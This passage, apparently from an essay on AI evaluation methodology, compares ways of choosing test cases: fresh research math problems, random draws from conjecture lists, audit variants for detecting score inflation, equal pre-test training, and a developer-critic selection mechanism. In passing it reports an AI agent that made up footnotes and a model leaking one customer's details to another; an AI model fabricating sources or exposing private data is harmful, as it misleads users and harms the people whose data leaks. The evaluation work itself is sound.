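Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the cases for faults or judging what they represent. Its benefits are unproven, since Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though they had only four private ones to study.

### Fresh problems from mathematicians

First Proof does not need lasting secrecy because it uses each problem once and then publishes it. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten questions from their own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, and no solution had appeared online or in a talk. They posted encrypted answers and released the readable versions about a week later, on 13 February.

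Anyone could take part, which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI put its own tally at five or more, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). Scientific American reported that the rules did not allow human mathematical input, but Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes an OpenAI statement that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

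For the second batch, in June, the organisers therefore ran every system themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems.

The third batch, in October, tested five systems. Under a new scoring rule, a system could lose points for a wrong answer and scored zero for declining to answer. First Proof (2026) reported that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The table shows the results for OpenAI's models alone and for ProofCouncil, a scaffold built by academics that relies mainly on those models.

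| | June 2026 | Cost | October 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | \$117 | 7 of 10 | \$36 |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | \$3,186 | 9 of 10 | \$1,888 |

ProofCouncil's June result would probably have been seven if a technical fault had not stopped it from answering one problem. Among the other October entries, Anthropic's Siege declined to answer five problems and got three right, while a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, got none right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports these figures and gives the pass mark as 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

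The results are strong evidence that these systems can solve research problems they have not seen. They are weaker evidence of progress between June and October, although the systems probably improved. The standard error of the difference between 5 out of 10 and 7 out of 10 is about 21 percentage points. The problems also changed, and the limit on the length of the human proofs rose from 8 pages to 12. The organisers could distinguish the effect of better models from that of easier problems by also running June's model on October's problems.

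Using new cases prevents anyone from preparing for those exact cases, but it doesn't make them representative. Abouzaid and colleagues chose their first ten questions by hand, after trying about twenty on AI models, but described them as "sampled from the true distribution of questions" that mathematicians work on. The page limit ruled out questions with long proofs, and most of the ten were steps in larger works whose main results AI could not then produce.

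They said that ten questions were too few for a benchmark, and that the test covered only the last stage of research, proving a statement that is already precise. It left out choosing which questions to study and inventing the theories needed to answer them.

The method is also hard to repeat often. The organisers estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve a few suitable questions a year. Each submission needs two or three expert referees.

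### Random draws from a large pool

The choice of problems can greatly change a score. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems in October, but averaged 14% on the 82 open problems in *OpenProblemBench* (2026). *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a third set of 68 problems, of which the model solved 3%. Bloom picked them for their interest and difficulty from 652 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The three scores are compatible because First Proof's problems had short solutions that someone had already found, while the problems in the other two sets had remained unsolved despite attempts.

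Adamczewski and Bloom also repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI's famous solutions to open problems are "a numerator without a denominator", because people announce the successes and not the failures.

Drawing problems at random from a list gives a known total against which to count successes. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 1,924 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, after removing those that did not seem to be open. They drew 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that a paper with dozens of conjectures counted no more than a paper with one. Three OpenAI models tried the conjectures in order of increasing strength, each attempting only those that the previous model had left unresolved.

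The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, covering about 62% of the 200 sampled conjectures. When Jenne and colleagues had the models review these solutions, 84% passed, equal to a little over half of the sample. No experts checked them, and some were less impressive than they sound. One counterexample was the trivial group, the simplest object in its field, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude.

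The study therefore solved the problem of choosing cases but not of marking them. Each attempt cost about \$1 in the first round, but giving all 125 solutions two or three expert referees each, as First Proof does, would take 250 to 375 reports.

A random draw still offers some protection even if developers can see the whole pool. Suppose the pool contains 2,000 cases, a developer practises on 100 of them, and the evaluator then draws 20 at random. On average, only one of the 20 will be a case the developer practised on, and the 20 will still be a fair sample of the pool.

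But the pool may stop representing questions outside it. An AI model can easily memorise 2,000 answers, unlike a student facing Hanushek's huge bank of school questions. The evaluator's random draw would then correctly show that the model passes nearly all the cases in the pool. To stay representative, the pool has to keep growing or contain questions nobody has answered yet. Jenne and colleagues' list does both for now, since they update it weekly and its problems have no known proofs to memorise.

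### Audit variants beside the known cases

An evaluator who wants to keep using known cases can write audit variants of them and test the AI on both. The simplest estimate of score inflation is the score on the known cases minus the score on the variants. The score on the known cases stays inflated, but readers can account for the inflation when they draw conclusions.

The variants may be slightly harder or easier than the originals, so the evaluator should also run older models whose developers couldn't have prepared. If $K$ is the score on the known cases and $V$ the score on the variants, the corrected estimate is

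$$\text{inflation} = (K_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{new}}) - (K_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose a new model passes 90% of the known cases and 70% of the variants, while older models pass 50% and 45%. The older models' 5-point gap seems to come from the variants being harder. Subtracting it from the new model's 20-point gap leaves 15 points of inflation.

Small sets make this estimate very rough. With ten known cases and ten variants, the 20-point gap alone has a standard error of about 17 points. With 100 of each, it is between 5 and 6 points. The evaluator also has to write new variants regularly, because the old ones become known cases once people publish them or developers find them in their logs.

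Variants that resemble the originals too closely will miss preparation for the whole type of task. The parallel form missed it in Koretz's school district, and 47 other drawings could have missed it in the pelican audit. Even a new problem can closely resemble an old one, as in First Proof's second batch. Richard Schwartz had recently settled a question, open for almost 50 years, about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. For First Proof, he wrote a variant to which his published theorem did not directly apply.

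Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. A pass is therefore good evidence that a system can adapt a known argument, but weak evidence that it could have found the argument itself. To test whether it could, the evaluator would need problems much further from anything in print, and matching their difficulty to the original would be mostly guesswork.

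### Preparing every model equally

An evaluator can give every model the same amount of preparation instead of trying to prevent it, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. In their method, train-before-test, the evaluator trains each model on practice material for a benchmark, then tests it on separate questions from the same benchmark. To test 61 models on 24 benchmarks, they had to train 1,464 versions.

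They measured how well two benchmarks agreed with a number called Kendall's $\tau$. If the two rank every pair of models the same way, $\tau$ is 1, and if they agree on only half the pairs, $\tau$ is 0. In general, leaving out ties,

$$\text{share of pairs ranked the same way} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

After equal preparation, the average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, which one might have expected to agree from the start, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

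This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, though the size of the effect is a little less certain. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the method may work less well on benchmarks in general. Better agreement also doesn't prove that the rankings are right for other kinds of work, since nearly all the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or something similar.

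The method is difficult to apply to the models most people use. Developers of closed models don't release the parameters, which are the numbers that training changes. Some developers sell training on a customer's own examples, but an outsider can't confirm that two companies give their models equivalent practice, and the evaluator would have to give the companies the practice material. Zhang and colleagues used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

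Train-before-test also needs many training examples. Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000, far more than someone with ten favourite prompts has. The result is useful mainly to a company that plans to train a model for its own work, since a company that will use the model as released should test it without extra training.

### Letting a developer and a critic choose

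A developer and a critic could choose the cases together using the Quantile Mechanism, in which one side sorts the cases into groups and the other picks one from each. Cohen and colleagues propose it for juries, mass lawsuits and the commissions that draw electoral districts. It would protect an AI test from a biased choice of cases even if neither side were fair.

If the mechanism's assumptions hold and the two sides choose 20 of 1,020 tasks, the model's pass rate on those 20 will be within 2.5 points of its pass rate on all 1,020. By comparison, for a model that passes 80% of tasks, the pass rate on a random draw of 20 has a standard error of about 9 points.

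The assumption of opposed interests fits fairly well, since a developer wants tasks its model will pass and a critic wants tasks it will fail. It fits even better when two rival developers choose tasks for a contest between their models, because whatever helps one hurts the other.

The assumption that both sides know how the tasks rank is much less realistic. A developer can run an unreleased model on all 1,020 tasks, but a critic usually can't. Each rival developer knows only its own model's results. And if everyone had complete results, they would hardly need to choose 20 tasks, unless marking was too expensive or neither side trusted the other's records.

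In Cohen and colleagues' version for cases where only one side is informed, the developer would sort the tasks into equal groups, and one task would be drawn at random from each. But the developer may still prefer to sort dishonestly. Suppose its model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and needs 18 out of 20 to win a contract. If the developer sorts the tasks honestly into 20 groups of 50, the model will pass every task in 16 groups and fail every task in the other four, so it will score exactly 16 and lose. If the developer mixes the tasks up, the model has about a 21% chance of scoring 18 or more. Cohen and colleagues' argument for honest sorting assumes that the informed side dislikes risk, but a developer that has to reach a pass mark may want more risk.

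The developer could also change its model after the selection. *Selective Settlement and the Integrity of the Bellwether Process* describes a similar problem in mass litigation, where companies settle the riskiest cases before trial. For AI, a simple remedy that courts lack is to freeze the model version before anyone chooses the tasks.

Even if applied perfectly, the mechanism would miss rare failures. With 1,020 tasks and 20 picks, the lowest pick is the model's 26th worst task. If the model fails only 25 tasks, the mechanism will never select one of them, but a random draw of 20 would include at least one about 39% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that a different division into groups can select any ranks, including the worst, but the developer and the critic would then have to know which tasks hold those ranks.

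### Using tasks from real jobs

The methods so far protect a set of cases from preparation or from a biased chooser, but the cases may still come from a pool that is unlike the work people care about. One response is to take tasks from actual jobs, as OpenAI's GDPval does for a wide range of US occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), creating GDPval took hundreds of experts and probably cost millions of dollars.

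Models reached the level of human experts on GDPval soon after its release, yet AI's effects on the economy were still small in February 2026. The article takes this as a sign that the benchmark's tasks are too clean, with clear instructions and a definite end, unlike much real work. That may well be true, but slow economic effects are weak evidence for it, because companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, even one that does the tasks perfectly.

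The article's writer, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, instead tried AI agents on three tasks from his own job: rebuilding an interactive website for a complex economic model, writing an article for the newsletter, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and found no result he would actually use. The copying was tedious but easy for him, yet the agents failed at it as badly as at the other two tasks, and one made up the footnotes.

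METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, found that this limit was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than in its main results. A benchmark of ordinary programming tasks would not have predicted this difference.

These results describe the agents of early 2026, but the method's limits remain. The writer chose tasks he expected to be hard and graded them himself, knowing that an AI had done them. He says the three tasks don't fully represent his job. He also expects to move on to other work once AI can do these tasks, so the job they are meant to represent would change as a result of the progress he is trying to measure.

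A tester could choose tasks at random instead of by judgement, but would first have to decide whether to draw from a list of tasks or from working time. If someone's week consists of 60 five-minute emails and one 30-hour report, a random draw from the list will pick the report one time in 61. An alarm set for a random working minute will go off during the report six times out of seven. Drawing from the list suits a tester who wants to know how many of the tasks AI can do, while drawing from working time suits one who wants to know how much of that time AI could save.

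### How to spend 20 cases

Suppose an insurance company has a log of 10,000 customer requests but can afford to have people mark a model's answers to only 20. Which 20 it should choose depends on what it wants to know.

An organization choosing between two models should draw 20 requests at random from its private log, which avoids a biased choice. Because the log is private, the models are fairly unlikely to have been prepared for those exact requests. Both models should answer each request once, and the graders should not know which model wrote which answer. If the models differ on 30% of requests, however, the true gap must be about 10 percentage points for a random 20 to put the better model ahead 80% of the time.

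The company can detect a smaller gap between the two new models if it has records of how earlier models did. Suppose the earlier models nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed on each of 60% of the requests, and the two new models differ only on the other 40%. Drawing all 20 test cases from that 40% lowers the smallest gap the company can detect from about 10 points to 6.5. It must then multiply the measured gap by 0.4 to estimate the gap across the whole log.

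A new model may be worse at the easy requests, like the successor to Model B in the office example. The company could draw four of its 20 cases at random from the requests it would otherwise skip. If a model now fails 10% of those requests, the four cases will catch at least one failure about 34% of the time, which is poor protection but better than none.

The company also shouldn't expect to be certain which model is better. If all 20 requests come from the informative 40%, the models should differ on about 15 of them. Even if the models are equally good, one will win at least 11 of those 15 about 12% of the time. If they cost the same, the company can reasonably pick the winner anyway, since it has to pick one and the winner is more likely to be better.

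Suppose the company has chosen a model and worries that the model sometimes reveals one customer's details to another. If this happens in 1% of requests, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including an example. If all 20 are clean, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

Here the company should use its judgement to decide where to look. It might suspect requests that mention two people with the same surname. Suppose these make up 5% of the log but account for four-fifths of the failures, and the model fails on 16% of them. If the company tests 20 random requests from this group, it has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it picks the wrong 5%, the chance may be only about 4%. If it suspects four groups, one of which is the right one, and tests five requests from each, the chance is nearly 60%.

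Running a model is usually much cheaper than marking its answers, so the company could also run the model on all 10,000 requests. A program could flag any answer that contains a name or policy number missing from the customer's own file, and people could then mark the 20 most suspicious answers. This would miss any leak that the program can't recognise, such as a description of someone's illness without a name. If the markers find a leak, the company will need a new random draw to estimate how often leaks happen.
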